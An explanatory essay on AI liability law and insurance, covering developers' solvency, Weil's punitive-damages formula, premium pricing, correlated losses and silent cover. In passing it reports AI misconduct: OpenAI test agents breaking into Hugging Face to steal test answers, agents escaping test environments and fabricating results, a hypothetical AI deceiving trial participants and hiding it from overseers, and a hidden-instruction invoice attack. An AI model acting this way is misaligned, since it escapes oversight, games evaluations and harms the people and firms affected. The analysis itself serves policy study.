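Trout asked in 2025 whether each company could survive a sudden $20 billion liability from a catastrophe. That is the most coverage a company could get by combining insurance policies, the largest of which cover a few billion dollars each. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because most of their value lay in algorithms, which sell for little in a bankruptcy, and in staff, who can leave. xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and controlled a large supercomputer. Trout could not tell whether OpenAI would survive, because that depended on whether its investors would put in more money after a disaster or rush to sell.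 Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, probably would not have survived unless it could raise more money.

Anthropic would now pass. It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its October 2026 prospectus, so a $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of its money. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. In November Anthropic sold shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026), although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing holders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. xAI also has more money behind it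 now that it belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic is less financially secure than its cash suggests. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a disaster cut its revenue, its suppliers and the victims could have claims on the same money.

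A catastrophe could also cost far more than $20 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's market value is less than a tenth of that and would probably collapse if the company were responsible for such a disaster. Every developer is judgment-proof against harm on that scale. Weil notes that courts struggle to enforce judgments against companies with few assets in the country where the harm occurred, so a foreign developer may be judgment-proof against much smaller harms.

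Trout came to doubt that limited assets are the industry's main problem. The simple model assumes that a company cares only about the money it has now, and ignores its future profits and whatever else its leaders want. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and puts more weight on the race for market share. This is only an intuition about two people, but if it is right, any remedy that relies on expected damages will have less effect than the simple model predicts.

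### Weil's remedy

No court can collect trillions of dollars from a bankrupt company. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, and the way it failed suggests that the harm could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

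Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

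The general formula comes from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- *N* is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that would be too large for victims to collect.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm from the same conduct that the developer could pay for, so *CP / CT* is the plaintiff's share of it.
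- *EP* is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uncollectable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the larger risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the larger risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

In the clinical trial, each participant's share of the payable harm is 1/100 and the elasticities are equal, so the formula gives $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million per participant.

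The elasticities matter when a system does several kinds of harm. Suppose the deceived participants suffered only $5 million of the harm, and hospitals lost the other $5 million because the system overcharged them through simple arithmetic errors. Precautions against deception might have an elasticity of 1 and precautions against bad arithmetic 0.2, for an average of 0.6. The participants would then receive about $1.67 billion in punitive damages and the hospitals about $0.33 billion. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is for the deception, which had more to do with the catastrophe.

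A court would also need to decide which harms are too large for damages to be collectible. Weil told AXRP that courts should start with a low cutoff, near the size of the largest insurance policies, and raise it for any developer that can insure for more. A developer with $100 billion of coverage would face compensatory damages for harms up to that amount and punitive damages for the risk of larger harms.

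### How likely must a warning be?

The size of the award should depend on how likely a payable warning case was. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion deploys a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The firm can lose only its $50 billion, so it expects to pay $5 million, leaving $995 million of expected harm that it has no financial reason to prevent. If a payable warning case has a 10% chance of occurring, the award must be $9.95 billion for the firm's expected payment from such a case to equal that $995 million.

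| Chance of a payable warning case | Award needed | What the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.99 billion | $995 million |
| 10% | $9.95 billion | $995 million |
| 2% | $49.75 billion | $995 million |
| 1% | $99.5 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | $995 billion | $50 million |

Below about 2%, the judgment-proof problem returns, because the firm cannot pay the punitive award either. Courts could charge a richer developer for rarer warnings; with the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand, the threshold would be about 0.75%.

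Weil's formula produces these larger awards if *CT* is the payable harm that the developer should have expected beforehand. A 10% chance of $10 million in payable harm makes *CT* $1 million, so if that harm occurs, the plaintiffs together receive ten times *N*. But Weil also suggests that courts could set *CT* by estimating the payable harm the system has actually done, as in the clinical trial example. The plaintiffs then together receive exactly *N*, which is enough only if a payable case was certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, the developer's expected payment would be a tenth of what it should be.

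Even at the right size, these awards deter catastrophes but don't compensate their victims. The money goes to the people hurt in the smaller accident, although Weil discusses diverting part of it to an AI safety fund. A developer that has paid a $10 billion award also has $10 billion less to compensate the victims of any later disaster.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In 2024 Weil told AXRP that a warning case might involve a system that took over a server and harmed some people before anyone shut it down. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test may be such a case. Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that about 700 AI agents took part over several days without human instructions. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face believed for five days that criminals were attacking it. Cameron recounts in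 *The five-day gap* that the company rebuilt the affected machines and hired forensic specialists. Porcaro (2026) calls the reported data loss fairly benign in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

The payable harm would be Hugging Face's repair costs. The company has not published a figure, so this example assumes $5 million. The elasticity would depend on which precaution the jury had in mind. Stronger containment and faster detection would also help against a much more dangerous escape, while moving the test answers somewhere safer would have prevented little besides this intrusion.

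*N* would be much harder to settle, because the intrusion shows that the models could get out and do something nobody wanted, but not how close they were to doing anything catastrophic. If a reasonable developer would have put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from such a test at one in a million, *N* is $1 million, which is less than the repair bill. At one in a thousand, *N* is $1 billion, or 200 times the repair bill.

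A court may never have to decide, because Weil's scheme depends on a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said that the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A public interest law group sued the company on September 29, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Such an order might improve OpenAI's containment, but it would not make any developer pay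 for the risk it took.

### Malice and the Constitution

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The plaintiffs in the Hugging Face suit may be able to show recklessness, since they allege that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Most victims of AI accidents will have no evidence of recklessness. In the clinical trial, for example, the developer may have believed that its system was safe.

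Weil thinks the malice rule does not serve deterrence well. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky argued years ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes paying. If only one victim in four sues, that victim should receive four times the harm, whether or not the injurer was malicious. Weil applies the same reasoning to harms so large that nobody could collect. But the courts did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, and Weil told AXRP not to expect them to follow him either. Many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, and on that view it makes little sense to impose them on a developer that did nothing outrageous.

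The Constitution is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Weil's clinical trial participants would receive punitive awards of 200 times their compensatory damages. If the payable harm in the $50 billion firm's warning case were $10 million, the $9.95 billion punitive award would be 995 times that amount. Trout also objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that nobody has used punitive damages this way before and that the change would affect all of tort law.

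Weil replies that a legislature could drop the malice requirement, and that a statute would warn developers in advance, which might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern. Advance notice does answer the complaint that a huge award is an unfair surprise, but it is less clearly an answer to the award being out of proportion to the injury, so courts might strike down even a statute.

Passing such a law would also be hard. Weil concedes that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes that if politicians become alarmed enough to consider banning some AI systems, making developers pay for the risks they create will look moderate by comparison.

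A statute would probably also have to change how the law values death. In almost every state, relatives can claim for what they themselves lost when someone dies, but nobody can claim for what the life was worth to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since no relatives would be left. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but expects the rule to make juries undervalue catastrophes that kill many people.

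### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

Weil would estimate *N* by testing the model. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, and another the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm over these routes gives a minimum, because the testers will have missed others.

The jury must then judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident. This is in tension with Weil's argument that juries are better placed than regulators because they have seen how the system failed. He reconciles the two by letting jurors treat the failure as evidence of what the developer should have known, but not as proof that a catastrophe was likely. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived sick people may struggle to apply that distinction.

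Trout expects the estimates to be improvised and to vary widely between courts. A developer facing awards this unpredictable might decide that its money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety work.

Weil told AXRP that juries' estimates can be rough, as long as they are not systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This works for a company that can pay any award, but less well for the companies the scheme is meant for. When awards vary widely, a developer with limited assets can expect to pay less, even if juries are unbiased. Suppose the right award against the $50 billion firm is $9.95 billion, but nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $99.5 billion. The average award is right, but the firm can pay only $50 billion of the large one, so it expects to pay $5 billion, about half of what it should.

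A fixed formula would reduce the variation. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed listing ways AI could kill everyone and raising punitive damages by a set rule for each item that applies to the case. Weil objects that the weights are arbitrary and that many of the items are matters of degree. He would accept a statutory formula that tracked the risk well, but told AXRP that nobody knew how to write one yet.

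He also points out that every other policy depends on the same estimate. A regulator that requires a costly precaution has implicitly judged, before seeing the system fail, that the risk is large enough to justify it. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator does not have to charge a developer $10 billion on the basis of its estimate.

### Missing and suppressed warnings

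The scheme gives developers little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would come without warning. For example, a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage, or a terrorist's first attempt to use a model might succeed. Weil accepts that developers may take too much risk if they are confident that there will be no cases in which they would have to pay, and that other policies would then be necessary. He adds that the warnings need not occur, because developers will take care as long as they expect them.

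Evidence since 2024 is somewhat encouraging on this point, because warnings in the broad sense are common. In a May 2026 report described by Rosanes, the testing organisation METR documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results. The incidents involved all the major developers. But a fabricated result inside a laboratory gives no outsider a reason to sue, and misbehaving agents reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

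Compulsory insurance, which Weil also wants, would partly fill this gap, because an insurer has to price a risk even if no accident has revealed it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that insurers would have their own capital at stake when they assessed a developer. But that capital is at stake only up to the policy's limit, so an insurer that owes at most $20 billion has no more reason to worry about a $10 trillion disaster than about a $20 billion one.

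Developers might also prevent the warnings without reducing the risk. Suppose the $50 billion firm makes payable accidents rarer without making the catastrophe less likely. If courts set awards correctly, cutting the chance of a payable case from 10% to 5% saves the firm nothing in expected punitive damages, because the award doubles. Cutting the chance from 2% to 1% saves it $495 million, because it cannot pay the larger award. Cutting it from 2% to zero saves the full $995 million.

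Weil acknowledges this exception when he sets out the formula, and he told AXRP that it worries him. The elasticities help somewhat, because they make awards largest for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. But they have no effect on a developer that never has an accident whose damages it could pay. A court would also struggle to tell whether such a developer had made its system safe or had only trained it to avoid small mistakes.

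## How insurers set a premium, and where AI defeats the method

An insurer has to set a premium before it knows what a policy will cost. Suppose the imaginary firm has taken its first precaution, so it has a 0.4% chance each year of a $200 million accident. It also has a 3% chance of a $30 million accident. As before, the firm pays the first $10 million of any loss, one insurer covers the layer from $10 million to $60 million, and another covers from $60 million to $150 million.

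### Building a premium

Each insurer starts with its expected loss. The lower insurer would pay $20 million after the smaller accident and its full limit of $50 million after the larger one. It therefore expects to pay 3% of $20 million plus 0.4% of $50 million, or $0.8 million a year. The upper insurer pays only after the larger accident, so it expects to pay 0.4% of $90 million, or $0.36 million a year.

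Both insurers have to charge more than that. In a bad year an insurer pays out far more than it collects, so it keeps capital in reserve, and the investors who supply the capital want a return on it. Suppose each insurer reserves a tenth of its policy limit and its investors want 8% a year. Each also adds a margin in case its estimate of the odds is wrong. Commissions, inspections, claims handling and profit then take a quarter of the final premium.

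| | $10 million to $60 million | $60 million to $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $0.80 million | $0.36 million |
| Return on capital | $0.40 million | $0.72 million |
| Charge for uncertainty | $0.30 million | $0.27 million |
| Expenses and profit | $0.50 million | $0.45 million |
| Premium | $2.00 million | $1.80 million |
| Premium as a share of the limit | 4% | 2% |

The insurers then adjust the premium for the firm's accident record and their inspectors' findings. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Nuclear insurers' premiums can differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' reports. A 25% discount would cut the lower premium to $1.5 million, or 3% of the limit.

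The upper layer costs less per dollar of cover, but its premium is five times the expected loss, compared with two and a half times for the lower layer. Most of the difference is the return on capital. Cover for rare, large losses is therefore expensive relative to the expected loss, even when everyone agrees on the odds.

Disagreement about the odds makes the problem worse. If the true chance of the large accident is 4% rather than 0.4%, the upper insurer should expect to pay $3.6 million a year, twice its premium. Insurers who discover they have misjudged a risk this badly can raise prices enormously. According to Trout, the premium Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

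### Pricing without a claims history

A motor insurer can estimate the chance of an accident from records of millions of past ones. An insurer without such records can work out how an accident would happen and estimate the chance of each step. Insurers already price hurricane and earthquake risk with models of this kind.

Consider an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers. A criminal could send it an invoice containing hidden instructions to transfer $5 million elsewhere. Suppose an insurer makes these estimates:

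- There is a 50% chance that somebody tries this in a given year.
- The agent obeys the instructions 10% of the time.
- A filter that checks payments misses the fraud 10% of the time.
- Staff fail to stop the transfer 20% of the time.

Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of losing $5 million, so the expected loss is $5,000 a year. But if the filter runs on the same AI model as the agent, the same trick may work on both. The third figure would then be close to 100%, and the expected loss would be about $50,000 a year. The insurer therefore has to know how the parts of the system depend on each other as well as how often each one fails.

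*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends this sort of scenario analysis and proposes making an AI system's autonomy one of the main factors in its premium. Zhu's scale runs from chatbots that only give advice, through agents that need human approval and agents that act alone, to teams of agents and systems that control physical machinery. The same model could cost much more to insure when it runs a factory than when it drafts emails.

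Trout and colleagues offer a rough formula:

*Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − margin)*

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 5 million customer conversations a year. One in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim is $20,000, so the expected loss is $100,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because the system has good safeguards, by 1.5 because mistakes in banking are costly, and by 1.25 because the same failure could hit other policyholders too, which gives $150,000. If 25% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the premium is $200,000.

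Trout and colleagues would measure exposure by how much AI a customer uses, rather than by revenue or headcount, as insurers usually do now. A bank that doubled its AI conversations would pay about twice as much. To estimate severity, insurers can use ordinary claims, since a chatbot that leaks customer records does much the same damage as an employee who leaks them. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, shows how bad a failure could get. Performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks, show how often it fails in normal use.

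Unlike claims data, these tests measure the specific system the insurer is covering, as it is now. But they are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If the bank's agent gets through 10,000 test conversations without a serious mistake, the insurer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in 10,000. Over 5 million conversations, that could still mean 1,500 claims costing $30 million, which is 300 times the expected loss in the example. Testing can price everyday errors fairly well, but pricing a failure that happens once in a million conversations would take an enormous number of tests.

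### Four novel risks

Trout has looked at how well insurers priced four risks that were once new to them. The main measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Trout puts the usual target at 40% to 60%.

Cyber insurers did well at first. In 2017, the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%. That ratio understates what NotPetya cost insurers because it excludes claims under property insurance, including one of about $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and premiums did not rise much afterwards, according to early reports.

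Loss ratios then jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which sent people home to work on poorly secured computers. Trout and colleagues describe the same episode as a surge in ransomware, which insurers might have softened by demanding better security earlier. WannaCry was also ransomware, so insurers had already had a warning.

During the pandemic, life insurers did fairly well because they already modelled epidemics and held capital against them. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics.

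Nuclear insurers have the best record of estimating risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

Before September 2001, insurers failed to price the risk of terrorism. They usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then cost insurers $32.5 billion.

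Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" competently but fail with "unknown unknowns". Known unknowns are dangers insurers have identified but can't measure precisely, such as a reactor accident, while unknown unknowns are dangers they haven't considered at all. The distinction is useful but easier to draw in hindsight. Insurers knew about terrorism in 2000 but missed how large an attack could be.

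Good loss ratios are also weak evidence about catastrophes. The upper insurer in the earlier example expects a claim once in 250 years, so it would probably look very profitable for decades even if it charged far too little. Nuclear and cyber insurers priced only the part of the risk they agreed to carry. American nuclear insurers' maximum cover has not grown much since 1957, adjusted for inflation, and cyber policies exclude or restrict many catastrophic losses.

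Most of the AI catastrophes that worry researchers, such as engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, are known unknowns. An insurer that deliberately covers a frontier developer will at least think about them. Insurers that cover factories or lost income, and do not think of themselves as insuring AI, may face bigger surprises.

### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed nine criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, applies them to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content.

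| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, at a predictable rate | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell chance failures from built-in ones |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services across the economy |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Fines and reputational damage could make the typical claim large |
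| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the odds | There are few past claims, and uses vary widely |
| Hidden information | A customer who does not know much more than it does | It struggles to check how a customer manages its AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers its costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Limits | Cover large enough to be worth buying | It hesitates to offer high limits |
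| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Cover may extend to harmful or biased content |
| Law | Clear rules that permit the cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

The first five criteria are actuarial, meaning they concern the insurer's ability to calculate the risk. Every criterion that generative AI violates outright is in this group, and Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and hidden information. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

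Jia and colleagues are least convincing on average loss. They rely on examples such as large misinformation campaigns and regulatory fines, not on a record of claims. Many everyday claims are closer in size to Air Canada's CAD 812. A high average loss wouldn't rule out insurance anyway, since insurers routinely cover aircraft and ships. Jia and colleagues themselves expect enough losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate how often they occur, so everyday risks will probably become easier to price.

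The maximum possible loss is a more lasting obstacle. Insurers will learn very little about an engineered epidemic from more claims about bad chatbot advice, and no amount of data will reduce the losses such an epidemic would cause.

### A thousand policies that depend on one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 0.1% chance per year of a total loss. On average, the insurer pays $10 million a year, or $10,000 per policy.

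If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay for at most two a year. It will pay for more than five less than once in a thousand years, so $50 million would cover the losses in almost any year. At the same 8% return as before, this capital costs $4 million a year, or $4,000 per policy. The premium before expenses is $14,000, or 0.14% of the limit.

Now suppose that all 1,000 policyholders rely on the same AI model and would suffer their losses together if it failed. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 99.9% chance of paying nothing and a 0.1% chance of paying $10 billion. To be sure of honouring its policies, it needs $10 billion in capital, which costs $800 million a year. Each policyholder would therefore have to pay $810,000, or 8.1% of the limit, which is nearly 60 times the earlier price.

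Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the foundation models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Every business using that version would have had the same problem at the same time. But each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on them keep a rival's model as a backup. Trout and colleagues think the risk of correlated AI losses is currently low or manageable, though they expect this to change quickly.

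A common cause of claims can also be legal. If an appeal court held that AI models are products, as the trial judge did in *Garcia*, every insurer's expected claims could rise on the same day, even if the insurer had spread its policies over many different models. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

There are also too few frontier developers for an insurer to pool their risks. An insurer can rely on averages across 1,000 independent customers, but not across five. Trout and colleagues therefore aim most of their proposals at the many businesses that build on or use frontier models, and expect catastrophic cover for frontier AI to need different institutions.

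### What an insurer cannot see

The formulas also depend on the insurer knowing what it is covering. When researchers tried to make several companies' similarly capable models reproduce copyrighted books, the results varied dramatically. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the companies' safeguards. An insurer that charged these developers the same price would invite adverse selection. Jia and colleagues found hints of this in a survey of 600 people involved in buying business insurance, where demand was higher among firms that used generative AI heavily or had suffered serious failures.

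Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, may also be too optimistic. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had mature controls for autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and underwriters may choose customers with better controls, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

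To set a more accurate premium, an insurer needs access to the system. It would want to know what the agent may do without approval, what training data the developer used, and what went wrong in testing. A developer has good reasons to refuse, since wider access creates security risks and the answers could help a plaintiff later. The insurer can offer a lower premium in return for access, but a developer that can pay most claims itself may not need the discount. If a customer has altered an openly published model, even the original developer may not know how it now behaves.

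Anything the insurer learns also goes out of date. The length of task that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Past claims can therefore lead an insurer to charge too much or too little. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, estimates that reported incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, the worst incidents became more serious. An insurer that looked only at the falling rate would cut its prices just as the largest possible claims were growing. The estimate is uncertain because it combines many kinds of incident and relies on public reports.

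Even after an accident, the insurer may not learn what happened. An agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because it left few records and does not always behave the same way.

### What counts as an AI loss?

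An insurer can estimate the odds correctly and still lose money if a court reads the policy differently than the insurer does. The best-known example is Merck's $1.4 billion claim for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and Western governments had blamed the attack on the Russian military. Merck argued that the exclusion was meant for armed conflict, not for malware that reached a drug company through accounting software. Two New Jersey courts agreed, and the parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

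Similar arguments are likely over AI, because most cover is silent, meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses by name. Trout and colleagues report that silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers have started to add exclusions, clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover, but these create disputes of their own. A widely used American definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content, without distinguishing a program that writes a poem from an agent that moves money.

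Insurers and policyholders may also disagree about what caused a loss. To limit correlated losses, an insurer might cover a deployer's mistakes but exclude failures of the underlying model. Suppose a clinic's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient. The fault might lie in the model, in the clinic's instructions to it, or in an out-of-date document that the chatbot consulted. An investigator could ask the model the same question without the clinic's additions, but the answer might differ only because the model's outputs vary from one run to the next. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the clinic would end up arguing over whether to pay the claim instead of over the price of the policy.

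It is also unclear how policies should treat an AI system that deceives people against its developer's wishes. Liability insurance commonly excludes deliberate harm, but in this case neither the developer nor the deployer intended harm.

Insurers and policyholders also dispute how many losses occurred. Billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the World Trade Center's twin towers was one event or two. Suppose an error in one dataset causes an AI adviser to give 400 customers bad advice, and each loses $100,000. The policy has a retention of $50,000 and a limit of $10 million for each event. If the bad advice is one event, the insurer owes $10 million. If it is 400 events, the insurer owes $50,000 for each, or $20 million. If the retention were $100,000, the insurer would owe nothing for 400 events. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should specify in advance what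 makes several AI failures a single loss.

Insurers can avoid some of these arguments by using a parametric trigger, under which they pay a fixed sum when a defined failure occurs, whatever the cause. Jia and colleagues report that insurers are experimenting with such triggers for AI. They suit measurable problems such as an outage or a rising error rate, but are less suitable for liability because the fixed payment may differ greatly from what a court later awards.

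### Certificates, shared data and catastrophe models

The proposed fixes mostly try to give insurers better information. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published a safety standard called AIUC-1. To earn a certificate, a company must show that it has specific safeguards and that its AI agent reaches set scores in tests. Each quarter, the certified company repeats the tests and the start-up revises the standard.

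Older standards are much less specific than AIUC-1. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The US government's voluntary framework mentions them and recommends safeguards but requires none. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source material, and makes certification depend on outside tests. An insurer can use the test scores directly to set its premium, and testing every quarter addresses at least part of the problem that AI changes faster than annual policies are renewed.

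Trout and colleagues, who make this comparison, disclose that three of them work for the company that owns AIUC-1. They expect insurers to learn from frequent audits which safeguards reduce losses, which means that the present requirements are still largely informed guesses. AIUC-1 also covers AI agents in business use but not the companies that supply the underlying models. It could help an insurer price coverage for a bank's chatbot, but it would do little to help price catastrophe coverage for OpenAI or Anthropic.

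Shared incident databases would help make up for the missing claims history. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records of what failed, why, and what it cost. The cost matters most for pricing, and public databases rarely include it. American antitrust law allows insurers to pool claims data, but insurers often prefer to keep their data private so they can price more accurately than their rivals. Large cyber insurers set up a joint data company only in 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have less reason to keep AI data private because it goes out of date within months. That also makes a shared database less useful for pricing, although records of how accidents happen would stay useful for longer than records of how often they happen.

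CSIS proposes that the US government run a database at its standards institute, NIST, modelled on the system pilots and others use to report aviation safety problems. It considers this the cheapest of its recommendations and the one on which the others depend. Voluntary reports will probably omit many of the near misses most relevant to catastrophes, because a developer has little to gain from describing how close it came to one. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. They add that insurers can't be relied on to fill the gap, because they have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information from potential plaintiffs.

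Catastrophe models would address correlated losses. A modelling firm would describe an event, such as a flaw in a popular AI model that lets attackers take control of every agent built on it. The firm would then identify which policyholders use that AI model, estimate what each would lose, and calculate the loss an insurer should expect to exceed only once in 100 or 250 years. The insurer could use the result to decide how much capital to hold and how many more users of that AI model to insure.

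Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks which models, cloud companies and software tools AI agents depend on. Mapping these dependencies is practical, and cyber insurers have already done something similar for cloud companies. The probability of the event is much harder to estimate. Modelling firms have faced the same problem with terrorism since 2001, and Trout reports that underwriters regard the firms' terrorism models as very uncertain but better than nothing.

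## What insurance AI companies can buy today

A business that uses AI in December 2026 probably has some insurance for it under policies that don't mention AI. Suppose a chain of clinics has a chatbot that answers patients' messages and an AI tool that screens job applicants. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the clinics' malpractice insurer may have to pay. If the chatbot reveals medical records, the claim goes to their cyber insurer. If the screening tool rejects older applicants, the claim goes to the insurer that covers employment disputes.

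### Silent cover

All of this is silent cover, meaning that the policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Insurers wrote most of them before generative AI was in wide use. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* gives the example of doctors who use AI, whose malpractice policies already cover such claims.

Trout and colleagues' estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent comes from a report they published in July 2026. The exposure is concentrated in four kinds of policy, according to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*:

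- Cyber insurance covers break-ins and leaked data.
- Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries and damage that a business causes to outsiders.
- Technology errors and omissions insurance covers faulty technical work.
- Directors and officers insurance covers executives who are sued over how they ran a company.

The reinsurance broker Lockton Re came to a view similar to the report's in February 2026, although some people in the industry think the report exaggerates the danger because the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells the alternative. CSIS quotes Lockton Re as finding that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks at all. If so, the clinics pay the same premium whether they tested their chatbot for a year or an afternoon, which invites moral hazard.

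Silent cover also leaves a business unsure what its insurance covers. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The claims alleged negligent design, as many of the suits against OpenAI do, so OpenAI's insurers may try the same argument. Arup's $25 million loss to fraudsters could fall under crime insurance, cyber insurance or cover for scams that trick employees. Rosanes expects insurers in such a case to dispute whether the employee sent the money voluntarily. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, a policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

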